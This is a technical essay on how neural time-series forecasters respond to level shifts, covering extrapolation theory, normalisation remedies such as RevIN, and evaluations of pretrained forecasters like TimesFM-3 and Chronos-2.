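Rocha and colleagues describe two separate conditions. The network must be able to represent the right function, and the training data must determine which function that is. Their example is a sawtooth curve with 50 teeth. A ReLU network can represent this curve exactly, but a network trained on three of the teeth will not reproduce the other 47.

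### A window that rises as a whole

Xu and colleagues did not test forecasting, so applying their theorem to a level shift is an inference. A window of 24 standardised values is a point in 24 dimensions. At the old level, this point is typically about 4.9 from the origin. The jump adds 10 to every coordinate, which moves the point by 49 in the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Because of the deviations within the window, the new point's direction from the origin differs from this one by about 4 degrees. A level shift is therefore nearly the kind of movement the theorem describes, and the forecast of a feed-forward ReLU network should eventually become a straight-line function of the level. The slope of that line plays the same role as the coefficient sum $S$ of an autoregression.

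There is some reason to expect a good slope. Standardised windows surround the origin, so the training data cover every direction at least thinly. They cover the direction of a level shift best because the series is persistent. Their standard deviation is about 3.5 in that direction, compared with 0.27 in the direction where values alternately rise and fall. An ideal network that met all the conditions of the theorem would recover the slope of 0.9 and forecast 145, like the linear autoregression. Raw values would be a worse starting point because they are all positive, so every window points in nearly the same direction from zero. The networks in the experiments failed when trained on similarly restricted data.

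Real forecasters break the theorem's conditions in at least two ways. The theorem assumes targets without noise, but noise accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in the running example. A network trained until it matches every target also fits the noise, which can change its slopes at the edge of the data. The theorem also does not cover GRUs, because their gates multiply one function of the input by another, and the result is not piecewise linear even with ReLU candidates.

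If the inference is right, training on one level does not by itself make a network's predictions stay at that level. A plain ReLU network's predictions would tend to follow the series, perhaps at the wrong rate. The GRU's failure would then need a further cause, such as saturation or closing gates.

The rate can also differ between upward and downward shifts. Rocha and colleagues trained fifteen small networks on $x^2$ with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but the outputs of fourteen networks kept growing on both sides because some units had positive input weights and others had negative ones. In the fifteenth, every input weight ended up positive, so for very negative inputs none of its units was active and its output returned to the output layer's bias. A forecaster like that would follow a rise in the level but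 stop responding once the level had fallen far enough.

### Image and text networks that fall back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become more unusual, a network's predictions often stop responding to them and drift towards the best constant guess. This is the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. Under squared error, it is the mean of the training targets, which is 100 in the running example. This matches the description of a GRU stuck near its old level.

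Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They trained networks on ordinary data, then tested them on unusual versions, such as sketches of objects instead of photographs, or blurred faces. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the best constant. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

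The tests with squared error were less like forecasting than the loss may suggest. The networks predicted the reward for each possible answer to an image. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. Networks that predicted a quantity, such as a person's age, used a different loss and predicted a spread as well as a mean.

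To find the cause, Kang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then tested them on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the signal from the input weakened as the images became less like the training data. Training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns, which match familiar images. Unusual images match those patterns less well, so each layer passes on less of their signal. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. The output calculated from these constants alone was close to the best constant guess. They saw similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

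Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Digits altered to cause errors produced a stronger signal than normal ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Faces with scattered bright and dark pixels did the same, and the network predicted higher ages for them. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the unusual input may have contained more of the features the network had learned to respond to.

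A level shift could be another such exception. The network has learned that high recent values mean a high next value, and the jump fills its input window with very high values, so the signal should get stronger, at least in the first layer. It could still weaken later, for instance if the gates of a GRU close. The output would then approach the same constant, but through a different mechanism from the one Kang and colleagues measured.

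### Which result applies to a forecaster

The results of Xu and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues concern different changes in the input, although they seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that get larger while keeping their direction. Kang and colleagues used inputs such as rotated digits and sketches, which have different patterns but pixel values within the usual limits.

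The number of input dimensions may matter as well. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many input dimensions, the function a ReLU network learns is almost constant until inputs become large, and an input can be unusual long before that. Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to grow without limit only in networks that predict an unrestricted number and have no normalisation layers. They expect outputs to return to a constant mainly where the inputs have many dimensions or something bounds the output.

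A forecaster can be in either situation. If it takes in one series and the whole window rises, the input grows tenfold in nearly the same direction, as in the straight-line case. The electricity network of Lai and colleagues took in 321 customers. If one customer jumps by ten standard deviations and the other 320 stay unchanged, the input at each time step grows by only about 15 per cent, but its direction turns by about 29 degrees. This is more like the case of an unusual image. A network might therefore follow a jump that all its series share but miss one that affects a single series.

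One could test a trained forecaster without waiting for a real shift. Take windows from the old level, add the same constant to every value, and plot the forecast against the constant, from −100 to 100. The forecasts should be one step ahead, because at 24 steps even the correct autoregression is back near 100. The explanations predict different curves:

| Observation | Straight-line continuation | Saturation | Return to the best constant |
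|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a rise of 50 | Above 100, by an amount that depends on the slope | At the top of the network's range | Near 100 |
| Forecast after a rise of 100 | About twice as far from 100 | The same as after a rise of 50 | Still near 100, or nearer |
| Forecast after a fall of 50 | Below 100, perhaps with another slope | At the bottom of the range | Near 100 |
| Values in the last hidden layer | Grow with the shift | Stay at their limits | Shrink towards what the constants alone produce |

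Inspecting a GRU's update gates would show whether its forecasts return to 100 because the gates have closed or because the signal fades between layers. Training with a different loss would test whether the network returns to the best constant forecast. That constant is the mean of the training targets under squared error and the median under absolute error, so on a skewed series, switching to absolute error should move the forecasts after a shift from the mean to the median.

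Training the same network several times from different random starting weights would also help. If the copies agree at the old level but disagree widely at 150, their response there depends mostly on the starting weights. If they all forecast 100, the architecture or the training method is consistently producing that forecast, even though the data do not require it.

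## Remedies that carry the level around the network

Forecasters have mostly worked around the failure, without settling its cause, by giving the level another route to the forecast. LSTNet adds a linear connection in parallel with the network. Other methods subtract the level from the input window, or divide the window by it, and then restore the level in the output.

### A linear path beside the network

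Let $x$ be the window, $g(x)$ the output of the network and $c$ the weights of the linear path, so that the forecast is

$$\hat y = g(x) + c^\top x .$$

A level shift adds $d$ to every value in the window. With $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones and $C$ for the sum of the weights in $c$, the forecast changes by

$$g(x + d\,\mathbf 1) - g(x) + C\,d .$$

If the network's output does not change with the level, the forecast moves by only $C\,d$ and misses by $(1-C)\,d$. This is the formula for a plain autoregression with $C$ in place of $S$. But the network and the path both contribute to the forecast at the old level, so training can leave $C$ far below the coefficient sum of an autoregression fitted alone. The shortcut weights are also decisive in Leisch and colleagues' theorem.

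If the network instead continues in a straight line with slope $\beta$, the forecast follows a fraction $C + \beta$ of the shift. Data from the old level determine this sum, which is about 0.9 in the running example, but not how it divides between the linear path and the network. A straight-line network retrained without the linear path would therefore follow the series about as well. But LSTNet without its autoregression failed to follow a jump in one customer's electricity use. That plot is evidence against straight-line continuation for a jump in one series out of 321, though it doesn't show whether the network saturated or returned to a constant. These two possibilities give different forecasts in the earlier example, $0.45x + 1.5\tanh(x/3)$. After the jump to 150, the forecast is 130 if the $\tanh$ part stays at its ceiling, but 122.5 if it falls back to zero.

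Following a change in the size of a daily cycle requires more of the linear path than following a level shift. Suppose a shop's hourly electricity use is 90 for eighteen hours a day and 130 for the other six, which averages 100. One model has a linear weight of 1 on the latest value, and its network has learned to add 40 at opening time and subtract 40 at closing time. Another has a linear weight of 1 on the value 24 hours before the target, and its network adds nothing. Both models have $C = 1$, so both follow a level shift in full if the network's output does not change with the level.

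Now suppose the daily swing doubles, so that use alternates between 80 and 160. One hour ahead, the model with the latest value is right for 22 of the 24 hours. It forecasts 120 both at opening time, when use is 160, and at closing time, when use is 80. Six hours ahead, it is off by 40 for 12 of the 24 hours. The model with the day-old value is right at every hour from the second day on.

The same holds for a daily pattern of any shape. Multiplying the deviations from the mean by $a$ adds $a-1$ times the target hour's deviation to the outcome, and $a-1$ times a weighted sum of the lagged hours' deviations to the forecast. The two can match for every pattern only if the lags include either the target's own hour or all 23 other hours, which determine the target hour's deviation because the deviations sum to zero. Either way, the lags must span the cycle. A sine wave is an exception, since its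 two latest values determine the next one with weights of 1.93 and −1, but these weights more than double any noise in the data and sum to only 0.93.

The lags that the path needs also depend on the forecast horizon. The LSTNet plot shows forecasts 24 hours ahead, where one lag is enough because the latest value comes from the same hour of the day as the target. A forecast three hours ahead would need the value from 21 hours before the latest one.

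### Differencing and subtracting the last value

A designer can fix the weight of the linear path instead of leaving it to training. The simplest choice is to add the last value to the network's output, $\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + g(x)$. This alone does not guarantee that the forecast follows a shift, because the network still receives the raw level. In the running example, the network learns the pull back to the mean, $-0.1\,(y_t - 100)$. If it extrapolates this linearly, the forecast from 150 is again 145. For the forecast to move by exactly the size of the shift, the designer must also remove the level from the input.

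Differencing does both. The network receives the step-to-step changes and forecasts the next one, which the forecaster adds to the last value. Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, compared differencing with using raw values, removing a straight-line trend beforehand, and using the date as the only input. They simulated eight kinds of trending series, 100 of each, and trained small networks of logistic units on the first 200 values of each series. They used the next 25 values to choose the network's size and the last 25 to test it. On series whose trend broke, networks with raw inputs had errors almost 20 per cent larger than those with detrended or differenced inputs. Differencing was also best or close to best for most of the other kinds, even for nearly stationary series with a coefficient of 0.97.

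For the logarithm of American gross national product, differencing lowered the networks' root mean squared error by 22 to 25 per cent. The training data ended in 1989 and the test ran from 1995 to 2001, when output was higher than at any time in training. If the networks with raw inputs had been unable to forecast above the training range, differencing would have lowered the error by far more, so they probably followed most of the growth. This may be partly because the validation years also lay above the training range, so choosing networks by validation error favoured those whose forecasts kept rising.

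A jump stays in a differenced window as one very large change, 22 standard deviations in the running example, until the window moves past it. A linear model responds by overshooting once. A network may respond unpredictably, though bounded units limit how far it can overshoot.

Zeng and colleagues used subtraction in a purely linear model, NLinear, which subtracts the last value of the window from all the others and adds it back at the end. For each horizon $k$ it has its own weights and constant:

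$$\hat y_{t+k} = y_t + b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{q-1} w_{k,i}\,(y_{t-i} - y_t) .$$

Collecting the terms in $y_t$ shows that NLinear is a linear autoregression whose weights on the raw values are fixed to sum to 1 at every horizon. *Noise or Signal?* (Fu and Yang, 2025) describes how NLinear and a sister model, DLinear, outperformed much larger transformers on many benchmarks and revived interest in simple linear forecasters.

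In the running example, we can calculate how much accuracy we lose by fixing the sum. The table gives root mean squared errors for a window of 24 values, with each model using the weights that work best at the old level. The errors listed for after the jump apply once the window contains only new values.

| Steps ahead | Autoregression, old level | Autoregression, after the jump | NLinear, at either level |
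|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 5.45 | 2.21 |
| 12 | 4.80 | 36.2 | 5.37 |
| 24 | 4.98 | 46.3 | 5.87 |

At the old level, NLinear is 12 per cent less accurate 12 steps ahead and 18 per cent less accurate 24 steps ahead, because it has to estimate the level from each window.

### Dividing by the level

*DeepAR* and some later methods divide by the level instead of subtracting it. In *Streaming Adaptation of Deep Forecasting Models using Adaptive Recurrent Units*, Deshpande and Sarawagi (2019) use a factor from *DeepAR*, which they give as 1 plus the average of the series, with the 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. They averaged over the whole series for most of their data, but only over the recent window for short series of weekly shop sales. This choice decides whether the method helps after a shift, because a factor computed once from the training data stays at the old level, while one computed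 from the current window moves with the series.

Even then, dividing by the mean treats every level shift as a change of scale. Suppose the shop's use rises by 50 throughout the day, so that values of 90 and 130 become 140 and 180 and the daily mean goes from 100 to 150. A network that has learned to forecast 0.9 and 1.3 times the mean now forecasts 135 and 195. It gets the daily mean right, but the gap between the two forecasts is 60 when it should be 40. The same forecasts would be exact if the shop's use had grown by 50 per cent instead.

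Slawek Smyl's ES-RNN, which won the M4 forecasting competition in 2018, takes the level from exponential smoothing. Each series has its own running level $\ell_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for the time of day or year:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} .$$

The method divides the window by the latest level and by the seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes the result to a recurrent network shared by all the series. It then multiplies the network's forecast by that level and by the target date's seasonal factor. Gradient descent trains the smoothing coefficients $\alpha$ of each series together with the network.

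Without seasonality, the level covers a fraction $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ of a jump after $n$ new values. With $\alpha = 0.3$, that is 83 per cent after five values and 97 per cent after ten. With a larger $\alpha$, the level adjusts faster but picks up more noise. When the level rises, the method scales up the whole seasonal pattern, as mean scaling does. But it also keeps updating the seasonal factors, so it can correct the exaggerated swing over the following cycles.

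### Reversible instance normalisation

The most widely used remedy removes both level and scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced it under the short name RevIN. For a window $x$ with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, and a network $g$, it computes

$$\tilde x = \gamma\,\frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} + \beta, \qquad \hat y = s(x)\,\frac{g(\tilde x) - \beta}{\gamma} + m(x) .$$

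The model learns the two numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training and then uses the same values for every window. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the current window, whereas ordinary standardisation uses fixed values from the training data.

RevIN makes the forecast follow any level shift or scale change exactly, whatever the weights of the network. To prove this, treat the steps with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as part of the network, and call the combination $G$. Write $z$ for the window after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The forecast is then

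$$f(x) = m(x) + s(x)\,G(z) .$$

Multiply the window by some $a > 0$ and add $b$ to every value. The mean becomes $a\,m(x) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$. The normalised window is

$$\frac{ax + b - a\,m(x) - b}{a\,s(x)} = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} = z,$$

exactly as before, so $G$ returns the same output, and restoring the new mean and standard deviation gives

$$f(ax+b) = \big(a\,m(x) + b\big) + a\,s(x)\,G(z) = a\,f(x) + b .$$

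Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) give this proof for forecasters in *Severe but Harmless* and show what it implies for the error. If a level shift adds $b$ to both the window and the outcome $y$, the new absolute error is $|f(x) + b - (y + b)| = |f(x) - y|$, the same as without the shift. Multiplying the data by $a$ also multiplies the error by $a$.

A $\tanh$ GRU inside RevIN still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is a fixed number of standard deviations above the window's mean, so it rises with the series. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, point out that the network inside can contain anything, including layer normalisation. They also prove the converse, that every normalisation-equivariant function has the normalise, process and restore form. If all the values in a window are equal, such a function must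 return that value.

Programs add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero (Saied and Fleuret use 0.00001). This makes the response to scale approximate for nearly constant windows, but the response to a level shift remains exact because the shift does not change the standard deviation.

The proof holds even for a network with random weights, so RevIN would fix the failure whether saturation, closed gates or an arbitrary response to unfamiliar inputs caused it. We therefore can't infer the cause from RevIN's success.

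### Forecast errors with and without it

Kim and colleagues reported large improvements on several datasets, and RevIN spread quickly. *NoRIN* (2026) called it a near-universal component of modern forecasting networks. Later tests of RevIN have found improvements less consistently.

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026, *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*) trained PatchTST, with and without normalisation. This transformer divides the window into short segments. They tested it on dates and users (customers, solar sites or road sensors) that were absent from training, and repeated most tests with five random starts. The table gives mean squared errors. For the last column, they computed the training loss on normalised values, before restoring the level and scale.

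| Dataset | Window and horizon (hours) | No normalisation | One mean and spread for all data | Each window's own | Each window's own, normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168 and 24 | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| | 504 and 504 | 60.82 | 23.04 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Solar power | 168 and 24 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| | 504 and 504 | 2.52 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Road traffic | 168 and 24 | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
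| | 504 and 504 | 17.87 | 6.99 | 8.29 | 8.26 |

On electricity, using each window's own statistics instead of a single mean and spread for all customers cut the error by about 95 per cent or more. Changes over time account for only part of that, because the customers also differ in size. When Berthelier and colleagues tested on new dates for the customers in the training data, the error at the shorter setting fell by 59 per cent, from 20.56 to 8.52. This reduction still reflects both shifts over time and differences in size. The comparison does not include a version that standardises each customer by its own training mean, which would be the closest match to the running example.

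On road traffic, the same change raised the error by 12 to 19 per cent. Traffic levels differ little between sensors and periods in these data, and Berthelier and colleagues found that normalising each window moved the training and test data further apart. They also found that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ made no difference anywhere. Computing the loss on normalised values helped most on electricity, perhaps because large customers then no longer dominate training.

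Fu and Yang added RevIN to DLinear, which splits a window into a smooth trend and a remainder and applies a linear layer to each. They also tried their own version of RevIN, which uses the median in place of the mean and a median-based measure of spread. ETTh2 is a set of hourly readings from an electrical transformer in a power grid. The error measure is again mean squared error.

| Dataset | Steps ahead | DLinear | With RevIN | With the median version |
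|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| | 720 | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Exchange rates | 96 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| | 720 | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Electricity | 96 | 13.3 | 104.0 | 12.9 |
| | 720 | 25.0 | 36.8 | 24.9 |

On electricity, RevIN made the squared error 96 steps ahead nearly eight times as large but only doubled the mean absolute error, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a few very large misses must account for most of the squared error. Fu and Yang attribute them to extreme outliers in the input windows, which distort the mean and spread. The median version avoids this problem. Berthelier and colleagues' result seems to contradict this one, but they had first removed customers with many missing values and windows that were constant throughout, which may have avoided much of the problem.

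Outliers cannot explain RevIN's poor result on the exchange rates, because the median version did almost as badly at 720 days. A linear model without normalisation can pull its long-range forecasts towards the training mean, but both kinds of normalisation prevent this. That pull would have helped if the rates moved back towards the mean during the test.

### A jump inside the window

The proof assumes that the whole window has moved. For as many steps as the window is long, it contains values from both levels, and then each method depends on how it estimates the level. In the running example without noise, the estimates for a window of 24 values are:

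| New values in the window | Last value | Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.3$ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 115.0 | 102.1 | 100 |
| 6 | 150 | 144.1 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 12 | 150 | 149.3 | 125.0 | 125 |
| 18 | 150 | 149.9 | 137.5 | 150 |
| 24 | 150 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150 |

With half the window at 100 and half at 150, the mean is 125, a value the series never takes at either level. The standard deviation is about 25, compared with typically 3.5 for a window of the same length at a single level. After normalisation, the old values enter the network as −1 and the new ones as 1.

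Suppose the network has correctly learned from ordinary windows that nine tenths of a deviation from the level remains at the next step. It then treats the latest value, 150, as a temporary high, one standard deviation above a level of 125. Its forecasts are $125 + 0.9 \times 25 = 147.5$ one step ahead, 132 at 12 steps and 127 at 24. These are closer to 150 than the fixed autoregression's 145, 114 and 104, but the error at 24 steps is still 23. The inflated standard deviation also makes the forecasts worse, because it multiplies the network's output. If the network predicts a rise of half a standard deviation, the forecast rises by 12.5 instead of a typical 1.8.

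When the level jumps by much more than the noise, the first new value in a normalised window of 24 becomes about 4.8 ($\sqrt{23}$), the largest value any such window can contain. Normalisation limits how extreme a single input can be, but it does not make the window resemble those seen in training, so the network's gates or units may still respond badly until more new values arrive.

Longer windows prolong the problem. With hourly data, Fu and Yang's windows of 336 values span two weeks, and the longest in Berthelier and colleagues' tests span three. A week or more after the jump, the mean of such a window is still halfway between the old and new levels.

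Unlike the last value, the median ignores a recording error, but it also ignores a real jump until about half the window comes after it. Fu and Yang treat this as a general dilemma, since nothing in a window shows whether a sudden spike is noise or the start of a new regime. They tried choosing the method for each dataset in advance, using RevIN where changes were frequent late in the window and a refined median version elsewhere. This did worse than using the simple median version for every dataset, which had the best average rank.

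A steady trend creates a similar gap between the window and the future. If a series rises by 0.1 an hour, the mean of the next 504 hours is about 50 above the mean of the last 504. RevIN restores the window's mean, so the network has to supply the difference. Berthelier and colleagues show that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ cannot supply it, because RevIN applies them to the input and reverses them on the output. They tried separate output constants for groups of similar series, with starting values taken from the average gap in training. On artificial series with a constant gap, this lowered the error by 15 per cent. In real data the gap kept changing, and the method did not work.

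Other extensions try to forecast the future level. Dish-TS trains one small network to estimate the level and scale of the window and another to estimate those of the horizon. SAN normalises short slices of the window and predicts the statistics of future slices. Both could respond to a jump inside the window sooner than normalising by the plain mean would, but trained components predict the level, and these may again respond badly to values outside the training range.

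### When the level carries information

Removing the level also discards any information it carried about the future. Suppose that the share of time a road sensor is occupied rises through 20, 30 and 40 per cent and then reaches 50. A forecaster with RevIN that correctly forecasts the 50 must also forecast 110 per cent after 80, 90 and 100, because the second window is the first plus 60. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example, in which a signal flattens out at a ceiling. Two windows with different continuations become identical after normalisation, and no network between the normalising and restoring steps can distinguish them.

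Discarding the level also makes forecasts worse for series that have no ceiling but return to a fixed mean. In the earlier comparison, NLinear's error at twelve steps was 12 per cent higher because it had no stored level. A fever that fills the whole window is a worse case, because RevIN forecasts the same changes from the patient's temperature as it would from a healthy person's.

*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) calls this loss over-stationarisation, meaning that normalisation has removed changes the network needs to predict bursts. A transformer compares the positions in the window to decide how much each should influence the others. After normalisation, a gentle fluctuation and a violent one of the same shape become the same numbers, so the transformer relates their positions in the same way. The paper's remedy keeps the normalisation but feeds the original statistics back into the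 attention layers, where the comparisons take place. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) reports the same problem in predicting arrival times. Its restoring step also uses only the stored mean and variance and has no learned parameters.

Feeding the statistics back into the network removes the guarantee that the forecast will follow a level shift exactly. A window mean of 150, for example, then enters trained components that received only means near 100 during training. How much this matters depends on how strongly those components affect the output. A designer therefore has to decide which level changes are meaningful for the series.

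*NoRIN* raises a different objection, which is that RevIN and its successors only shift and stretch the data, so they cannot change the shape of its distribution, for example by making a skewed one symmetric. This matters when large values become more extreme while ordinary ones stay the same, but not for a pure level shift, which leaves the shape unchanged.

### Refitting a linear part as data arrive

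The remedies above keep every trained weight fixed. Deshpande and Sarawagi's adaptive recurrent unit instead refits a small linear model for each series after every observation, while the main network stays the same. The network turns each input into a vector $h_t$, which here includes a constant 1. The unit keeps running sums and solves a least-squares problem from them:

$$A_t = \rho A_{t-1} + h_t h_t^\top, \qquad v_t = \rho v_{t-1} + h_t y_t, \qquad \theta_t = (A_t + \lambda I)^{-1} v_t .$$

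Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. The ageing factor $\rho$ sets how quickly old observations lose weight. The local forecast for a target date is $\theta_t^\top h$, using that date's $h$. Each update uses only the old sums and the new observation, without gradient descent or stored history.

How fast this follows a jump depends on $\rho$. If $h_t$ contained only the constant, the local forecast would be a weighted average of the past. With $\rho = 0.9$, it would reach about 133 after ten values at the new level. With $\rho = 1$, all past values are weighted equally, so after 1,000 values at the old level and 24 at the new one, the forecast would still be at 101. Other entries of $h_t$ can speed this up if they take unusual values at the new level, because the fit can then associate the higher outcomes with those values. Deshpande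 and Sarawagi tried factors between 0.9 and 1 for the unit, and $\rho = 1$ gave the best validation results in every experiment except one on road traffic. On their data, learning the stable patterns of each series apparently helped more than reacting to sudden changes.

When new observations kept arriving after training, the unit lowered the root mean squared error by 13 per cent on weekly Walmart sales, by about 5 per cent on daily sales at Rossmann shops and on electricity data, and by 2 per cent on road traffic data. None of these tests separates level shifts from other changes in the data.

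Two more trained layers then combine the local forecast with the main network's result to produce the output. Those layers have fixed weights, so a local forecast of 150 may be as far outside their training range as the raw series was for the original network. Deshpande and Sarawagi also tried using the local forecast directly, which avoids this problem. In a test with a single forecast period, this made the error on the Rossmann data 80 per cent higher than with no local fit, and it also raised the error on the other four datasets they tried.

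## How forecasters of 2025 and 2026 respond to level shifts

Unlike the early GRU, pretrained forecasters normalise each input window by its own statistics, much as RevIN does, and have trained on a huge number of series at many levels. Both differences affect how they respond to a level shift. A recent example is Google's TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters released on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that its training data contain more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and synthetic series. Synthetic training collections often include level shifts, but Google has not documented the synthetic series in this one. A user gives such a model a stretch of past values, called the context, and gets forecasts without fitting anything, so the weights stay fixed, as they did in the frozen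 GRU.

If a pretrained forecaster handles a shift well, either difference could be the reason, and most tests so far change both at once.

### A jump inside the context

Ebrahim and fellow statisticians at Alexandria University compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on nine artificial processes. They fixed the processes, methods and error measures in a written protocol before making any forecasts. In one process, the level changes at each step by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5, and each value is the level plus noise with standard deviation 2. After 70 per cent of the context, the level jumps by 20, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The methods forecast the 12 values after the context. The test used 200 series at each of four lengths.

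The scores below are the mean absolute error of the forecasts divided by the average absolute change between consecutive values in the context. The last column gives the approximate score of a forecast that stayed at the old level, calculated from the parameters of the process rather than taken from the study.

| Context length | Values after the jump | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic exponential smoothing | Last value | Staying at the old level |
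|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 6.5 |
| 48 | 14 | 0.825 | 0.925 | 0.869 | 0.947 | 7.5 |
| 96 | 29 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 1.006 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.934 | 8.4 |

All four methods followed the jump. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate at the two middle lengths, and exponential smoothing was the most accurate at the shortest and longest. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the standard errors were between 0.017 and 0.036. A forecaster given the process and the date of the jump would score about 0.7 at length 24 and 0.85 at length 200, so with 60 values at the new level there was almost no room for improvement.

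The linear methods in this test had an easier task than the frozen autoregression of the running example. The software fitted them separately to each series, including the jump. Automatic ARIMA can also difference a series first, which makes its weights on past values sum to 1. Apart from the jump, both ARIMA and exponential smoothing include the true process as a special case. TimesFM-3 matched them without being fitted to any of the series.

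The methods differed more in their prediction intervals than in their forecasts. After the jump, the classical methods' 80 per cent intervals contained 97 to 100 per cent of outcomes, because the jump had inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89 per cent. The narrower intervals were better here because the simulation never produced a second jump. On a series that jumps often, the wider intervals might be better calibrated.

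TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, and its forecast is the middle one. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of the nine instead, the error on this process rose from 0.835 to 0.875. The predicted distribution must therefore have been lopsided, perhaps because it gave some probability to a return to the old level.

In a second version of the test, the jump ranged from 3 to 15 noise standard deviations, up or down, and came 50 to 85 per cent of the way through the context. TimesFM-3 seemed to improve relative to ARIMA as the jump got larger, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The direction of the jump made no detectable difference to the comparison. Normalisation does not guarantee this, because the equivariance proof covers only multiplication by positive numbers. A network may still respond differently to a series turned upside down.

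### Forecasts of a decline from a plateau

Twelve steps may be too few to show whether forecasts drift back towards an old level. Ebrahim and colleagues later regenerated the series with a horizon of 48 steps and added two more pretrained models, TimesFM 2.5 and Amazon's Chronos-2. One of the processes grows along an S-shaped curve from 20 towards 200. In contexts of 200 values, the curve had almost levelled off when the forecasts began.

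All three pretrained models forecast a decline. By the 48th step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM 2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2, while the series itself stayed near 200. Their scaled errors over the 48 steps were 8.37, 12.22 and 5.30 respectively, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

Ebrahim and colleagues say that they cannot establish the cause. At least two explanations are possible, though nobody appears to have tested either. One is the window mean. The curve's parameters put the average of the context at about 66, since the series spent most of the 200 steps near its floor and only the last 16 or so within 10 of the plateau. All three forecasts moved towards that average, as they would if a normalised network had learned that values far above the window's mean usually come back down. Another explanation is the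 training data, because searches and page views for a topic often surge and then fade.

On the same kind of curve at the same length, TimesFM-3 was within 2 per cent of the best method over 12 steps, so the short test did not reveal the problem. Ebrahim and colleagues do not give separate 48-step results for the process with the jump, so it is unknown whether those forecasts also drift back.

On real data, TimesFM-3 sometimes made the opposite mistake and extended a recent movement much too far, as it did with the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. A few series where it did this raised its average error. For 101 American economic series between January 2025 and June 2026, its average scaled error was 0.607, against 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, though the difference was not statistically significant.

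### Weekends, quiet hours and other sensors

Bishi and colleagues, who gave the equivariance proof for forecasters, also tested whether the property holds in released models. When they doubled every value in a window of real traffic data, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to every value, its error changed by 0.78 per cent, which they attribute to a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For TimesFM 2.5, the largest deviation was below one part in a million. Neither model can therefore keep forecasting at an old level once its whole window has shifted.

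They then tested both models on three shifts in each of three real traffic datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hours to the rest of the day, and from most of the sensors to a group in another area. The table shows the percentage change in mean absolute error for Chronos-2 and then TimesFM 2.5.

| Data | Weekends | Off-peak hours | Sensors in another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, speed | −1.5, −4.5 | −28.3, −35.5 | +18.7, +20.6 |
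| Bay Area, speed | −51.4, −48.1 | −52.9, −54.7 | −19.9, −20.1 |
| San Diego, traffic flow | +28.6, +8.4 | −33.7, −35.2 | −26.1, −25.7 |

The error did not rise in 14 of the 18 evaluations. Bishi and colleagues compared these changes with the Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how severe a shift is. It is the average gap between the readings under the two conditions after each set is sorted by size. Of the three shifts in the San Diego dataset, weekends were the least severe, at 55 vehicles per 15 minutes compared with 93 and 142, but they were the only shift that made the forecasts worse. Across the nine shifts, the correlation between severity and loss of accuracy was −0.47, which is compatible with no relationship given so few cases.

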